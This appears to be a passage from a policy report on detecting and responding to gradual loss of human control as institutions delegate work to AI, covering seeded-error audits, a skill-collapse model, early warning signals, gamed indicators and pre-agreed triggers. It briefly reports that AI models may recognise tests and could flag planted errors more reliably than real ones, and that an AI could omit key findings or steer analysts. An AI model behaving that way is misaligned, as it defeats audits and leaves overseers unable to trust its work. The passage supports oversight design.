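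A steady detection rate does not rule out a loss of control. With 200 planted errors a year, the difference between two tests has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the test could miss a real decline. It also covers only the claims that officials review, and twice as many now bypass them. The first office should have experts check a sample of its automated claims and run a switch-off exercise. In general, rising automation or falling overrides are a reason to test, and a poor test result is a reason to intervene.

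### A model in which skill collapses

So far these examples assume a steady decline. If skill can collapse suddenly, a threshold based on past trends may come too late. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a mathematical model in which this happens. H is people's skill and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale as skill:

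dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation describes learning and forgetting. People learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets complete beginners start learning. People forget at a rate β as they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people (K − H), and peer pressure (δ) adds to it. Better AI therefore leads to more delegation, less practice and less skill, which widens the gap between AI and people and encourages still more delegation.

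Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability (K). Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They define the critical threshold K* as the value of K at which skill falls most steeply. This is about 0.85, though it ranges from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. In the model's equations, full skill stays stable until K reaches 1, but random variation in the simulation pushes people into dependence at lower values of K.

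They estimate K by dividing AI's scores on professional benchmarks by human experts' scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. An alarm set at K* would therefore have gone off in 2023 and stayed on since, but it would not have shown which workplaces were losing skill.

Recovery in the model does not retrace the decline, a property known as hysteresis. Full delegation with no skill is stable at every value of K. Replacing the AI with a weaker one would not help, because people who can no longer do the work would still get better results by delegating it. They would have to stop delegating while they relearned the work.

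It is unclear how long relearning would take. Park and colleagues say in one passage that going from no skill to half takes about 2,000 time steps, and in another they give a recovery time of about 78 steps. With AI removed entirely, their equation and standard settings (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) put the time from no skill to half at ln(102) / (0.05 × 1.01), or about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill would fall by 94% in the same time. These settings do not support their claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. In the model, people stay trapped mainly because they keep delegating.

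Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not its threshold or its two stable states. They call K* a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. The evidence for the rates is also weak, because they fitted each rate to a single observed decline, such as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, and a model with a free parameter can always match one number. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, but used internet adoption in place of AI and accept that the fit cannot establish cause.

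The model is more useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether skill drops abruptly when an office gets a better AI, and whether it returns when staff work without AI for a while. In the simulation, regularly doing a fifth of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31 at K = 0.90. But the model assumes that practice helps, so this is weak evidence for any particular amount of practice.

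### Slower recovery and rising variance

Park and colleagues suggest watching for signs that ecologists and climate scientists have studied in systems approaching tipping points. A ball in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further. Similarly, a system near a tipping point should recover from shocks more slowly and fluctuate more.

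A simple model shows how the two signs are connected. Suppose a fraction φ of any disturbance remains after one period. If φ is 0.5, a ten-point fall in detection after a software outage shrinks to 1.25 points in three periods. If φ is 0.9, 7.3 points remain. The variance of the series is σ²/(1 − φ²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks, so for shocks of the same size it is about four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when φ is 0.5.

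These signs have a poor record outside simulations:

- **Lakes.** O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton in nine lakes. They found few true tipping points, and most indicators did no better than chance.
- **Beehives.** Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five colonies that collapsed with five that survived. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rising variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. A falling average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66.
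- **Financial markets.** *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash it covered, but also seven times when no crash followed.

Successful examples can mislead too. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapse by chance can display the same patterns, so researchers who study only collapses will overrate the signs. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with several interacting parts, the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. The most worrying result for institutions comes from simulations in *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021), where the signs were harder to detect when a slow system came under fast-changing pressure, a situation much like that of a ministry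 adapting to AI.

Ten yearly figures are far too few for these methods. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) cites guidelines of at least 30 to 50 observations in each time window. Analysts often make the window half the length of the series, so yearly data would have to cover 60 to 100 years. If an analyst split ten years into two halves of five, the variance would have to rise more than sixfold to pass an ordinary 5% significance test. Finding no warning sign in so short a series would not be reassuring either.

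*Monitoring resilience in bursts* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting round this by collecting data intensively for short periods and comparing the results. An office could plant errors every week for a year to measure detection, then do the same three years later. This helps only if detection recovers from shocks within weeks, because frequent readings add little information if recovery takes years.

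Ten yearly figures can still show a steady decline, since a fall of two points a year adds up to 18 points by the tenth test. As with the beehives, the level of an indicator is probably a better guide than its fluctuations.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also mislead because people have a reason to change it. Suppose a regulator takes a low override rate as evidence of careless review and requires every office to overrule at least 3% of recommendations. One office reviews 10,000 claims, and its software gets 100 of them wrong. Its officials catch 60 of these errors and make no mistaken overrides, so they need 240 more overrides to reach the target of 300. If they reverse correct decisions, about 240 people will get the wrong result. They could instead change a harmless detail in 240 files, which would hurt nobody, but the override rate would no longer measure how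 carefully they review claims.

A target for detection is better because it rewards something useful, but offices could still game it. Managers might warn staff when a test is due, or choose errors that are easy to spot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar concern that AI companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own safety rules, because pausing development is so expensive.

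Independent auditors could choose the errors, plant them at random times and re-examine a sample of overrides to see how many were justified. They could also rotate the checks. For example, the regulator might publish ten possible checks and draw three at random after the year ends, so that an office would have to do reasonably well on all ten. Rotation makes results harder to compare over time, so at least one check should stay the same every year.

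AI developers face a version of this problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models can memorise the answers to public tests, and that evaluators increasingly keep test data private and change the tests. It also reports that models may recognise when they are being tested. An AI system that helps officials review claims might recognise planted errors and flag them more reliably than real ones, so auditors who plant errors should leave no trace of the edit in the file.

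### Agreeing on the response in advance

Even with honest figures, governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Bengio and colleagues and the UN Panel describe this evidence dilemma. Gradual loss of control makes it worse, because conclusive evidence that people can't take a function back from AI might not come until they try and fail.

One response is to agree in advance on what to do if an indicator crosses a threshold. AI companies already use "if-then commitments" of this kind, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on how to respond if it arrives. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such commitments settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action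 will be needed. It argues that states should be able to verify and enforce them.

A commitment about human control could match the cost of each step to the strength of the evidence:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Automation rises or overrides fall sharply | Auditors run a seeded-error test within three months |
| Detection of serious errors falls ten points below the baseline | The office automates nothing further until it passes a new test |
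| It fails a second test, or a switch-off exercise | Officials decide that class of case themselves until it passes |

The first step takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. RAND's proposed minimums for human members of decision-making groups could trigger responses in the same way.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance would also give governments a reason to act if, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns, no distinct crisis ever comes. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a 2030 scenario in which underemployment and unstable incomes spread without the rise in headline unemployment that would normally prompt a response. A trigger tied only to unemployment would not prompt action in that scenario, so the choice of indicator matters as much as the commitment to act.

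The main weakness is that whoever makes a commitment can withdraw it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that companies' triggers are internal and do not lead to a coordinated response. Governments could face the same pressure if keeping officials in charge disadvantaged them against a rival, so a trigger that binds several countries would probably last longer.

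### Two environmental assessments with different results

Regular assessments do not guarantee action. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required expert assessments at least every four years and let governments tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

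The IPCC's reports also led to treaties, and government policies have reduced the warming that scientists expect this century. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the first report appeared. The science was at least as thorough as the work on ozone, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Replacing fossil fuels affects nearly everyone, not just a few industries as replacing CFCs did.

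| | Ozone | Climate | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | A few groups of chemicals | Most energy use, and farming | AI use in most institutions |
| Main producers | A small number of companies | Many companies and states | A few leading AI developers, but many users |
| Alternative | New chemicals, at moderate cost | Clean energy, which has become cheaper | Trained people, who may become scarcer |
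| Who can measure it | Independent scientists | Independent scientists | Mostly the organisations that use AI |

Gradual loss of control has more in common with climate change. A firm or ministry that hands work to AI benefits immediately, while much of the harm falls on others later. In one respect it is harder than either problem, because people who can do the work without AI become scarcer with delay, whereas solar panels became cheaper while governments argued. An office that waits ten years to take work back from AI may have no experienced caseworkers left.

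Cheating would also be harder to catch than it is with CFCs, because no comparable physical test would show that a ministry's staff had stopped reading its files. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell.

As with ozone-depleting chemicals, a few companies develop the leading models, so governments could start by regulating those companies, although freely downloadable models would limit what this achieved. Governments could also copy the ozone treaty's design by starting with a short list of grave decisions, such as taking children into care, and requiring reviewers to catch at least a modest share of serious errors. They could then raise that minimum or lengthen the list in response to regular assessments. A treaty on all uses of AI would take much longer to negotiate and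 would affect many more interests.

### Warnings to institutions that rely on AI

The ministries that receive a warning may already depend on AI to read it. The UN Panel observes that most countries rely on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. A civil servant might ask such a system to condense a 300-page assessment into one page, and it could leave out the most important decline. The minister might not notice, just as the analysts in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues seldom noticed how far an AI agent had steered them. If the office, its auditor and the ministry all used the same model, they could all miss the same problem.

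A ministry could also understand the warning and still be unable to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut AI down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Its leaders would then have a strong motive to question the figures or the threshold. This is another reason to set the threshold while enough trained staff remain to carry out the response.

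Simple alarms would help with the first problem, because an official can compare a detection rate with a published minimum without software. Governments could also have a few people read the full assessment and write their own summary before they see one from AI. Auditors could test the ministry as they test a benefits office, by giving its staff a practice report with a serious decline in one table and checking whether the minister's briefing mentions the decline.
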